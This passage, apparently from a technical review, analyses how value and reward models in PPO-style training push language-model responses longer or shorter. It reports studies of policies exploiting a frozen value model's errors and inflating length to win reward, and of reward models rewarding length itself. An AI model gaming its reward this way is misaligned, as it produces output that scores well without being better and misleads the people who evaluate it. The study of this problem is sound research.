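| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

These four runs are the clearest evidence that length dependence in a value model can change the length of a policy's responses when the value model's score is the reward. The runs share the same models, data and settings, and whether responses get longer or shorter depends on the correction. But each condition has only one run, and the runs lasted different numbers of steps, so the sizes of the changes are less reliable than their order.

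The 56% run applied the entire correction curve, and length grew by a third. Length should have stayed about the same if the curve had removed exactly the part of the score that rewarded shortness. A straight line between the two middle runs would put zero change in length at a strength of about 20%, well below the full correction. The overcorrection of wrong answers may partly explain the growth, since about half of the responses were wrong and could now gain from extra length.

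In the 56% run, the number of times a response stated its own answer also rose, from 1.8 to 67.9, and the share of responses that never closed their reasoning section rose from 25% to 91%. Across checkpoints, restating the answer correlated with held-out accuracy at −0.87, compared with −0.51 for length. The value model may have given higher scores to responses that repeated their answers, in which case some of the added length was a by-product. The researchers didn't test this separately.

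The 56% run also reached the highest AIME accuracy in the paper before its accuracy declined, so the value model's score contained information the policy could learn from. Because length and accuracy changed together, the runs can't show whether longer responses caused the temporary gain.

### What the threshold changed

With both the offsets and the threshold, length stayed within 13% of its starting value in three runs of 310 to 378 steps. The offsets were stronger in these runs (91% on the same scale) than in any of the continuous runs, so a weaker correction doesn't explain the stability. Once a response passes the threshold, a higher score doesn't increase the reward, so training no longer pushes the policy to adjust the response's length.

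Using a threshold without offsets did not stop responses from getting shorter. When any raw score above 0.6 received a reward of 1, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and held-out accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points. Long correct responses get lower scores than short ones, so more of them fall below a fixed threshold, and shortening one can still raise its reward from 0 to 1.

The full reward also became less accurate over time. At the start, it marked 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points more responses as correct than the verifier did, and by step 300 the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The value model ranked responses about as well as before, but more wrong ones passed the fixed threshold.

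After 300 steps, one of these runs averaged 41.1% accuracy on four benchmarks, and PPO with a verifier averaged 41.8%. Neither improved much on the starting policy's 40.0%, so the results are better evidence that length stayed stable than that the two methods learn equally well.

The PPO run with a verifier is also a useful control. It began with the same value model, and so the same length trend, but used the model only as a baseline, with λ = 1. Average response length stayed flat during training, as the theory predicts. However, PPO kept updating the value model, so its length trend may have changed.

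Other experiments suggest that a frozen scoring model is risky as a reward even without a known length problem. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) used a frozen value model to train a different type of language model on arithmetic puzzles. Within a few hundred updates, the policy exploited the value model's errors. Better pretraining didn't prevent this, but retraining the value model after every policy update did. Li and colleagues' longest thresholded run had 378 steps, so it doesn't show that their reward would keep working in much longer training.

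Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained policies using reward models that score each reasoning step. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations when the reward model had been trained on labels of correct and wrong steps. The same policy completed its training when the reward model had learned without such labels. These runs used RLOO, which has no value model, so the collapse can happen without one.

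### Why a group average leaves the length term in place

Another run kept the 56% correction and the continuous reward but replaced GAE with group-relative advantages, as in GRPO. Responses grew by 33.4%, almost the same as the 33.6% with GAE. More than 90% of responses hit the cap from step 150 on, compared with step 231 in the GAE run.

The near-identical growth is weak evidence of the relative strength of the two effects, because the 5,120-token limit stopped both. The average response started at about 3,800 tokens, so growing by a third brought it almost exactly to the limit. The difference in speed is more informative, but it comes from one run of each kind.

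Let $S_i$ be the value model's score for response $i$ in a group and $T_i$ the response's length. The reward is $S_i - b(T_i)$, and subtracting the group average gives

$$\left(S_i - \bar{S}\right) - \left(b(T_i) - \bar{b}\right),$$

where bars mark averages over the group. The average offset $\bar{b}$ cancels only the part that all the responses share. Unless they have the same length, each keeps its own length term. The same is true of any length dependence that remains in $S_i$.

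A short response and a long one might both score 0.70, with offsets of +0.10 for the short one and −0.12 for the long one. Subtracting the offsets gives rewards of 0.60 and 0.82, which average 0.71. The short response gets an advantage of −0.11 and the long one +0.11, entirely because of their lengths.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these into −1 and +1, the same advantages that a wrong and a correct response would get in a group of two. The division enlarges differences in score and offset equally within a group, but it gives extra weight to groups whose scores are nearly equal, where the offsets make up most of the difference. This may be why the group-relative run reached the cap sooner.

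Developers can use the same property on purpose. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLOO that gives correct responses a lower reward if they are long compared with other correct responses to the same prompt. With a penalty strength of 0.4, a correct response one standard deviation shorter than average gets a reward of 0.89, and one that is one standard deviation longer gets 0.71. RLOO then subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. This average is slightly lower for the shorter response, because it includes the 0.71 instead of the 0.89, so the shorter response gets the higher advantage.

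### The length trend depends on the cap

The value model was trained under caps of 8,192 and then 5,120 tokens, and it doesn't receive the current cap as an input. In a policy training run with a cap of 1,024 tokens, its average score was about 0.4 above the true success rate from the first step. Only 0.7% of the starting policy's responses could finish within that limit. The scores probably still reflected how such attempts would turn out under a longer cap.

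The length correction also had to be changed for a moderately shorter cap of 4,096 tokens. The researchers fitted new offsets, but correct and wrong responses still showed a difference of 0.049 between short and long until the offsets were multiplied by 1.7. In the run with this stronger correction, responses averaged 3,313 tokens over the first ten steps and 3,462 over the last hundred, even though about half of all responses hit the cap.

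### Early scores mostly reflect the problem

The scores at the last token can't show when the value model starts to distinguish one attempt from another. To find out, the researchers scored 1,024 responses, eight for each of 128 problems, after different numbers of tokens. They compared each score with whether the full response was correct.

The second column below gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between problems. The AUC compares unfinished attempts at the same problem, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

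| Tokens so far | Variation between problems | AUC within a problem | Problems compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 99.6% | 0.521 | 46 |
| 1,024 | 98.2% | 0.603 | 46 |
| 2,048 | 95.5% | 0.645 | 46 |
| 3,072 | 92.4% | 0.700 | 41 |
| 4,096 | 90.5% | 0.844 | 30 |
| 5,120 | 90.4% | 0.885 | 12 |

At 256 tokens, the value model already predicted correctness well across the whole set, with an AUC of 0.958. It did so almost entirely by separating hard problems from easy ones, since its scores barely distinguished future successes from future failures on the same problem. Other studies have also found value estimates that change little within a response.

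At 256 tokens, almost every response was still running, so the prefixes were at the same token position and position couldn't make their scores differ. If the value model gave lower scores to attempts it predicted would run much longer, scores should vary among attempts at the same problem. Such differences account for only 0.4% of the variation, so any length forecast that affects the score at that point must be mainly a forecast for the problem, shared by all its attempts.

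The hidden states could still contain a more specific forecast that the scalar head doesn't use. The attempts may also have diverged so little after 256 tokens that no model could predict which will be longer. Later prefixes give the value model more text, but the last rows of the table cover fewer problems, only those with attempts still running, so part of the rise in AUC may come from the change in problems.

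## Value models that barely change within a response

In the RFPO study, the value model's early scores barely distinguished one attempt at a problem from another. Three other studies from 2026 tracked value estimates within single responses and found that they hardly changed, even where the chance of success changed sharply. This is evidence that the value models' outputs do not closely track the number of remaining tokens, which falls by one at every step.

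### Measuring the true value of a prefix

Researchers can approximate the true value of a partial response by sampling $K$ continuations of it from the policy and averaging their rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this average is the observed success rate, and its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, where $p$ is the true chance of success. When $p$ is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.11 with 20 continuations and 0.04 with 128.

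*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to language models trained with PPO on mathematics. The value model's estimates were often far from the sampled values, and it barely beat a random choice when comparing alternative next steps in a solution. Replacing the value model with sampled estimates, while keeping PPO's other settings the same, raised accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH.

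They also found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success. An accurate value estimate would therefore be flat over much of a response, with occasional jumps, and a flat estimate is wrong only if it misses those jumps.

### Flat estimates where the true value jumps

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this failure value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1, no KL penalty and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$. For 64 responses, they sampled 128 to 256 continuations at every 5% of the response. The values estimated from these continuations often changed a lot between neighbouring points, while the value model's estimates barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

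The paper's example curves show a larger mismatch than is typical, because the researchers picked responses with large jumps. But a broader measure also showed flattening. As PPO training went on, a smaller share of the variation in the value model's estimates came from within responses, while its average estimate for a response became better at separating correct responses from wrong ones.

The sampled values may also leave out a real effect of length. Training capped whole responses at 8,192 tokens, but each continuation in the test could add up to 8,192 new tokens. A response with a 7,000-token prefix would have had only 1,192 tokens left to finish in training, far fewer than in the test. If the value model had learned to assign lower values to such prefixes because of the cap, those lower values would be counted as errors in the comparison.

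To test whether flattening also happens outside language models, the researchers used FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. The agent's moves have partly random results, so each cell has a probability of eventual success, which they could compare with the value model's estimate. As they enlarged the grid, the estimates became smoother and less accurate. However, they kept the training settings fixed, so the value model had more cells to learn without a matching increase in training. The test shows that flattening doesn't require language, but it doesn't separate the effect of a larger grid from that of too little training.

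### How the loss favours flat estimates

With $\lambda = 1$ and a single final reward, every token in a response has the same training target, $R$. Let $v_t$ be the estimate at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average estimate over the response. The squared error at one token is

$$(v_t - R)^2 = (v_t - \bar v)^2 + 2(v_t - \bar v)(\bar v - R) + (\bar v - R)^2.$$

The deviations $v_t - \bar v$ sum to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over the response:

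$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The term $(\bar v - R)^2$ measures how far the average estimate is from the outcome. The remaining term is the variance of the estimates within the response. For a given average, the loss is lowest when all the estimates are equal, so Li and colleagues describe the variance term as an implicit penalty.

Over many responses, however, estimates that change can have a lower loss than flat ones. Suppose every response has a 50% chance of success until its midpoint, when its outcome is settled. Accurate estimates are 0.5 in the first half and either 1 or 0 in the second. Their loss is 0.125, with 0.0625 from the fit and 0.0625 from the variance. An estimate of 0.5 throughout has no variance, but its loss is 0.25.

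The variance term causes flattening only if something prevents the value model from learning the accurate pattern. The model may fail to recognize the turning point, in which case changing its estimates only increases the loss. It may also memorize which training responses were correct, and it then gets zero loss on a memorized response by predicting the final reward at every token, including tokens where the outcome was still uncertain.

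The researchers' other explanation is that neighbouring tokens provide nearly the same training signal. For a linear scalar head, the gradient of the loss at a token is $2(v_t - R)h_t$, where $h_t$ is the hidden state. Neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text and have similar hidden states, so their gradients mostly push the head in the same direction. In the researchers' measurements, gradients became less similar as the distance between tokens grew.

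### Training on a few tokens per response

The proposed remedy, sparse PPO (SP3O), trains the value model only on the tokens at 30%, 60% and 90% of each response. For responses of at least 6,144 tokens, it also trains on the token at 95%. The value model still produces an estimate at every token, and the policy's update rule stays the same.

Compared with ordinary PPO, SP3O reduced the squared error against the sampled values by 36% at 30% of the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. SP3O trains on these same positions, so the results may overstate its benefit. The researchers subtracted each response's average before computing the error, so the figures describe changes within a response and would not show whether an estimate was too high throughout.

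SP3O also raised the policy's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, from 37.6% with PPO to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The reason SP3O works is less clear. The smaller model reached 36.6% accuracy when trained on three randomly placed tokens, slightly below its accuracy with ordinary PPO. Under either explanation, random placement should have brought some improvement, because random tokens are also usually far apart in a long response and also limit the variance term to three estimates. The result suggests that the choice of positions matters in a way that neither explanation covers.

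Selecting tokens by their relative position could introduce a length bias of its own. Most responses supply three training points regardless of length, so tokens in long responses get less weight. This can make early estimates too high if short responses succeed more often, as can averaging the loss within each response. The value model also gets no direct training on the first 30% of a response.

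During training, SP3O's responses were longer than PPO's. The two procedures differ only in how they train the value model, so this is some evidence that a value model can affect response length. The effect is probably indirect, because the value model is only a baseline at $\lambda = 1$. With a less noisy baseline, the policy may learn faster and so start producing longer reasoning earlier. The runs made two policy updates per batch, so the value estimates could also have affected which tokens PPO clipped.

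### Predicting the direction of a change

A value estimate that changes too little within a response could still move in the right direction. Wang and colleagues tested this while training Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO at $\lambda = 1$. At each of five checkpoints, they took 512 responses and sampled 128 continuations at nine points in each, from 10% to 90% of its length. They checked whether the value estimate and the sampled success rate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points.

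Agreement was 50.34% at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, so the value model did no better than random guessing. In one response, a false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the chance of success by 0.99, but the value estimate rose by 0.04.

The measure counts only intervals in which the sampled success rate changed. These made up about two-thirds of the intervals at the first checkpoint and half at the last. In the other intervals, a flat estimate would have been right, which fits the earlier finding that most steps make little difference.

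Agreement at the level of chance doesn't rule out a slow trend with token position. An estimate that fell slightly at every token would predict a decrease in every interval and be right whenever the success rate fell. It would be right less than half the time if success rates rose in many small steps and fell in a few large ones. The test therefore shows only that the value model did not follow the progress of the reasoning.

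### Adding up changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues designed their method, tracking-value PPO (TPPO), to represent changes in value directly. It uses the fact that each new token is evidence about whether the response will succeed. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} \cdot \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. If the current value is 0.5, the odds are 1. A token that is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones raises the odds to 3 and the value to 0.75. A second such token raises the odds to 9 and the value to 0.9. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions.

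An ordinary scalar head outputs a separate value estimate at each token. TPPO instead treats each output as a change in log-odds, adds up the outputs so far and converts the sum to a probability. It trains these probabilities on the same final outcomes as ordinary PPO, so the individual changes may not match the true likelihood ratios.

To isolate the effect of this design, Wang and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained both kinds of value model with the same loss. The ordinary model predicted the direction of change correctly in 50.70% of intervals, and TPPO's did so in 52.71%. Among intervals where the sampled change was larger than its standard error, the figures were 51.14% and 53.94%. TPPO's results were only modestly above chance, and its confidence intervals slightly overlapped the ordinary model's.

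In full training, TPPO raised average accuracy on mathematics by 7.0 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Better tracking of direction is unlikely to explain gains of that size by itself. At $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage is the reward minus the value estimate, so the level of the estimate is what matters. After the first checkpoint, the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with those computed from sampled values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did.

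The construction could make a length trend worse, because small errors add up. An error of −0.001 in log-odds at every token totals −5 after 5,000 tokens, which would lower an estimate of 0.5 to less than 0.01. Training on outcomes should correct much of this drift. On competition problems, TPPO's error grew towards the end of the response but stayed below ordinary PPO's.

### Estimates close to the group average

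A value model whose output is constant within a response can at best learn the average reward for the prompt, which is what GRPO and RLOO estimate from a group of responses. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how close PPO comes to this. Their State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB) includes a mathematics set with about 5,000 partial responses to 1,000 problems. They estimated the true value of each partial response from 20 continuations.

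The researchers froze the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and trained only the value model. They tested it on data it had not seen and again after training it on the test data, as happens when PPO reuses a batch. The average absolute errors were:

| Estimate | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value model on unseen data | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| Value model after training on the same data | 0.158 | 0.152 |
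| Average reward of 40 responses | 0.164 | 0.164 |

The value model and the group average could have similar errors but still give different estimates, so the researchers also subtracted the group average from each value estimate at $\lambda = 1$. The differences clustered tightly around zero. The spread was wider on unseen data, which the researchers attribute to an undertrained value model. They found the same clustering on science, general knowledge and programming questions.

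Training on the same data gave the value model a small lead over the group average, but some of that lead may be due to memorization. The measured errors also include noise from the reference values. With 20 continuations and a true value of 0.5, even an exact estimate would appear to be off by about 0.09 on average.

The two methods in the paper's title estimate values without training a value model. Numca treats the numbers in a solution as milestones. It groups partial responses that contain the same set of numbers and averages the final rewards of the responses that reached that set. Its error was 0.136 on the mathematics set and 0.217 on science questions, where numbers are rarer. The group average had about the same error on the science questions, 0.215.

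Hista estimates the value of a partial response by finding others with similar hidden states in the policy and averaging their final rewards, giving more weight to closer matches. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, its errors ranged from 0.119 to 0.173 across five subject areas, compared with 0.144 to 0.198 for a value model trained on the same data. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about progress that is missing from the output of a value model trained in the usual way.

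Unlike ordinary baselines, these estimates can include the final reward of the response they are used to evaluate, so the proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged doesn't cover them. If only one response contains a certain set of numbers, Numca's value for that set is the response's own reward, and the advantage there is zero. Long solutions probably reach more such sets, in which case more of their tokens would contribute nothing to the update.

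### Evidence that the estimates aren't empty

Other tests show that value estimates contain some useful information. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which value models chose the best of several possible next passages. The models chose correctly 60% of the time with two candidates, 39% with four and 20% with eight, against 50%, 25% and 12.5% for random choice. A value model that wrote out its reasoning before giving an estimate did better, at 71%, 49% and 33%, so the other models' weakness may come partly from having to produce a number in a single pass. In a separate test, increasing a value model's size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did not reliably reduce its error.

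*Privy to the Foil* (2026) found almost no correlation between step-by-step changes in PPO's value estimates and changes in sampled values. Even so, PPO's value model reached about 78% accuracy in pairwise comparisons at the last position tested.

Estimates may also become more informative over thousands of tokens. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) sampled 16 continuations from each of 256 prefixes and, for each one, used the value estimate after 10,000 new tokens, or the final reward if the response had already ended. Advantages based on these numbers had a correlation of 0.39 with advantages based on final rewards alone. Both calculations use the same reward for the responses that had already ended, so the correlation for the value estimates alone may be lower.

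### What a flat output leaves open

None of the three studies found a countdown in the value model's output, but a countdown would have done little to improve its predictions in their training setups. The value-flattening and TPPO experiments used no KL penalty and no discount, and the SVEB experiments scored only the final answer, also without a discount. In such settings, remaining length should affect a correct estimate mainly when the response approaches the generation cap. The results suggest that value models don't output a countdown when predicting the reward doesn't require one. A value model might still learn one under a per-token penalty, and the length value model of Zhang and colleagues learned to predict remaining length when trained to do so.

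A value estimate that barely changes within a response can still depend on the response's expected total length, because that expectation stays constant as long as the response goes as predicted. Prompts that usually lead to long responses could get low estimates from the first token on. The RFPO scan is consistent with this, since nearly all the early variation in scores came from differences between problems. But differences in difficulty would produce the same pattern, and none of the three studies separated the effect of difficulty from that of expected length.

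Probes of ordinary language models suggest that the value model's hidden states may also contain length information that its output does not reflect. Li and colleagues measured the effective number of directions along which these hidden states vary within a response and found a median of 4.33 for PPO and 5.63 for SP3O. Even for PPO, one of these directions could track position or remaining length, but the researchers did not test what the directions represent.

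### Why an earlier value model showed a trend

These flat estimates seem to conflict with the collapsed PPO run that led to VC-PPO, in which value estimates rose with token position. The experiments differ in several ways:

| Experiment | Stage of training | λ | Reward | Pattern within a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed PPO run | Value model copied from a reward model, without pretraining | 0.95 | 1 or −1 | Estimates rise with position |
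| Value flattening | Several stages of PPO, after a warm-up | 1 | 0 or 1 | Estimates nearly flat |
| TPPO's comparison with PPO | 100 to 500 policy updates | 1 | 0 or 1 | Direction of changes no better than chance |
| SVEB | Value model trained on a frozen policy | 0.95 and 1 | 0 or 1 | Estimates close to the group average |

The stage of training is the most likely explanation. A value model copied from a reward model can start with an arbitrary trend. At $\lambda = 1$, a trend unrelated to the outcome adds to the variance term without improving the fit, so training tends to remove it. The same pressure may also suppress real changes in value.

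Training at $\lambda = 0.95$ corrects such a trend much more slowly but doesn't seem to create one. In the SVEB experiments, where the value model started from an ordinary language model, the error at 0.95 was only slightly higher than at 1. The reward scale is also an unlikely cause. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 stretches the correct values without adding a slope, although it can change how far the initial estimates are from the correct ones. A direct test would follow one value model from its reward-model weights through PPO and compare its estimates with sampled values along the way.

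The λ used for the policy also determines how much a flat estimate matters. If the estimate is $v$ at every token, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t-1}(R - v).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - v$ at every token, much as in RLOO. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it shrinks quickly with distance from the last token, so nearly all the learning happens at the end of the response. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low values of $\lambda$ in language model training because they introduce bias.

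## PPO with reward models that prefer longer answers

For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on preferences replaces the verifier. If people tend to prefer the longer response, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and PPO then trains the policy to write longer responses.

Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that responses grew longer during PPO, but mostly treated this as a side effect. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of PPO's apparent improvement came from length. In one of its examples, a user asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the policy answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards, it wrote seven sentences and concluded that the reason was mostly choice and comfort.

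### How much of the reward gain came from length

They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, and Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogue responses that a language model wrote when instructed to be helpful or unhelpful.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped responses from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token bins. They calculated the difference in average reward within each bin, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more responses. If PPO had only made responses longer, this average would be zero.

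| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

Length therefore accounted for about 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The Stack figure is probably low because Stack responses started close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

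On WebGPT and Stack, response lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped, which left few responses to compare. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average length on WebGPT at 120 tokens. The share of the reward gain not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

This method counts any improvement that needs more words as a length effect. Adding a useful example improves an answer, but it also moves the answer into a group of longer answers. The figures show how much of the gain was associated with length, and some of that length may have been worthwhile.

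### Training on length alone

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{T}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Language models standing in for human annotators compared the resulting responses with those of the policy before PPO. A simpler comparison sampled eight responses from the original policy and kept the longest.

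| Dataset | PPO with the reward model | PPO with the length formula | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% wins, 230 tokens | 56% wins, 118 tokens | 48% wins, 141 tokens |
| Stack | 58% wins, 257 tokens | 59% wins, 252 tokens | 57% wins, 249 tokens |
| RLCD | 63% wins, 94 tokens | 64% wins, 98 tokens | 52% wins, 117 tokens |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. A preference for long answers among the judges may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses was longer than the average response from the policy trained on the formula, yet it won less often. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only runs also made responses on these datasets longer and less successful. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to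 lengthen its responses by adding description.

On WebGPT, training with the length formula added only 18 tokens to the average response. Training with the reward model added 130 tokens for almost the same win rate, so most of its extra length did little to make the judges prefer its responses.

### A small skew in the data, a strong preference in the reward model

The preference data favoured length only slightly. Always choosing the longer response would match the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. But when the reward models scored eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

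The researchers tracked each training pair to find out why the reward models prefer longer answers. The models' confidence stayed low on most pairs, and the pairs they learned to rank confidently were mostly ones where the longer response was the preferred one. When the models were confidently wrong, they tended to favor the longer response. It seems that the preferences were hard to learn and the models relied on length, the easiest cue.

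Strengthening the KL penalty, adding a length penalty and removing long responses usually reduced how much PPO lengthened responses. But responses were still longer than before PPO, and some runs failed to improve the reward at all.

Changing the preference data could work better. Balancing the Stack pairs so that longer and shorter responses won equally often reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. After PPO, responses averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the original policy, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's responses 57% of the time. But balancing left the correlation at 0.62 on RLCD, and on WebGPT it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to chance.

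Results with a harmlessness reward model are further evidence that the growth in length came from the reward. The model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO training on them did not make responses longer.

### What the value model does with a length bonus

With the earlier reward $Q + cT$, a quality term plus a bonus for every token, an accurate value model and $\lambda = 1$ give the advantage

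$$\hat A_t = \left(Q - \mathbb{E}[Q \mid s_t]\right) + c\left(T - \mathbb{E}[T \mid s_t]\right).$$

The value model subtracts the bonus for the expected length, so the policy gains only from writing more than expected. For example, let $c$ be 0.002 and let quality be the same for every response:

1. Responses average 200 tokens at first, so the value model learns to expect a bonus of 0.40.
2. A response of 250 tokens earns 0.50, which gives its first token an advantage of +0.10. A response of 150 tokens gives its first token −0.10.
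3. PPO makes the choices that led to the longer response more likely, and the average rises to, say, 220 tokens.
4. The value model trains on the new responses, and its estimate at the prompt rises to 0.44. A response of 210 tokens would have had an advantage of +0.02 before, but now has −0.02.

The cycle then repeats. The rising estimate doesn't slow the growth, because at $\lambda = 1$ it is only a baseline, as in the earlier choice between 100 and 300 tokens.

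The KL penalty can stop the growth. The best policy under a reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{R/\beta}$. If response lengths start out normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, and length is unrelated to quality, the average length of this best policy is higher by

$$\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{\beta}.$$

With a standard deviation of 50 tokens and $\beta = 0.04$, the strength that Singhal and colleagues used, the increase is 125 tokens. The value model doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect how quickly and smoothly training approaches the best policy, but not which policy is best.

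When $\lambda$ is below 1, the value model has more influence on how response length grows. Suppose its estimate is flat within each response, as studies of mathematics have found, and equals the average reward. A token $k$ places before the last one then has an advantage of $\lambda^k c\,(T - \bar T)$, where $\bar T$ is the current average length. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage is highest for choices that end the response about 20 tokens above the average. Once the average length rises and the value model's estimate rises to match the new average reward, the favoured length rises too. Until the estimate rises, the favoured length stays the same and growth slows.

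A value model copied from the reward model could further encourage longer responses until training corrects its estimates. If it scores every prefix as a finished response, its estimate includes the length bonus only for the tokens already written, so it rises by $c$ with each token. At $\lambda = 0.95$, continuing for a long time then gets an advantage of about $20c$, while stopping gets only $c$.

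All of this follows from the formulas, without direct evidence from preference training. Singhal and colleagues report rewards, lengths and KL divergence, but no value estimates. Direct comparisons of value estimates with length come from mathematics with verifiers, as in the RFPO study, where longer responses got lower scores. With a reward model that favours length, the trend should reverse. Researchers could check this by recording the value estimate at each prompt during PPO and comparing it with the average length and reward of the responses.

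### Length preferences in newer reward models

Preference data still tend to slightly favour longer responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a study of human preferences, reports a consistent but modest difference in length between chosen and rejected responses.

Removing the length difference between preferred and rejected examples may not stop a reward model from favoring longer answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a reward model on data in which the preferred examples were shorter on average, at 623 tokens including the prompt, compared with 707 for the rejected ones. Its scores still correlated with length on a reward model benchmark, with a coefficient of 0.533.

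A correlation like this doesn't prove that the reward model favours length for its own sake, since longer responses might also be better. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) held correctness fixed and varied length. For grade-school math problems, they paired an incorrect answer with either a concise correct answer (171 words on average) or a padded version of that correct answer (477 words on average). A reward model unaffected by padding would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases.

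Researchers tested how padding the correct answer affected the choices of five reward models. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several newer ones chose it less often. They attribute the reversal to efforts to remove length bias from the newer models' training data. One newer model, Skywork-Llama-8B, penalized padding even though its scores had a positive rank correlation of 0.267 with length across a broad benchmark.

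For PPO, the most relevant comparison is between responses to the same prompt, because any reward they all share becomes part of the value estimate and cancels. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured these correlations for the same five reward models, using 64 responses to each general instruction. The correlations for the four newer models were between −0.06 and 0.13, far below those that Singhal and colleagues found. But the DeBERTa model's correlation was only 0.17 on this test, so part of the difference probably comes from the prompts and responses.

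Responses can still grow much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training with GRPO on a reward model doubled one policy's average response length, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

### Policies trained on corrected rewards

Corrections for length bias have become more elaborate since *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), which proposed training separate parts of the reward model on length and on other features. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a possibly nonlinear curve to the relation between length and score. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a regularization term to the reward model's training. Policies trained with PPO on rewards from this regularized model did better than those trained on a standard reward model with a length penalty.

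Li and colleagues' method, DIR, uses a small classifier to predict from the reward model's hidden states whether the preferred response was the longer one. The reward model learns to predict preferences while making the classifier's task harder. This reduced the correlation between score and length only slightly, from 0.533 to 0.468.

They then used the corrected scores to train two 8-billion-parameter policies using PPO with a value model. The policy based on Llama 3.1 averaged 754 tokens per response with the standard reward model, 679 with DIR, and 722 with ALBM, an earlier method that penalizes the linear correlation between score and length. A judge model preferred the DIR policy's responses to the standard policy's 54.3% of the time.

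Average accuracy on nine benchmarks also rose, from 62.8% with the standard reward model to 66.2% with DIR. However, about three-quarters of that gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was 0.9 percentage points. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every token was less reliable, lowering average accuracy by 1.5 points for the Llama 3.1 policy and raising it by 0.9 points for the other policy.

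A correction can also look successful while strengthening the relevant length preference, the one among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which fits a curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses, but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among responses to the same prompt. For three reward models, the same-prompt correlation itself changed from positive to negative.

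If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get higher scores, a curve fitted to score against length includes those differences between prompts. Subtracting the curve then penalizes length too heavily within each prompt. PPO's value model can already subtract the differences between prompts, so removing them from the reward doesn't help the policy, but the excessive penalty remains.

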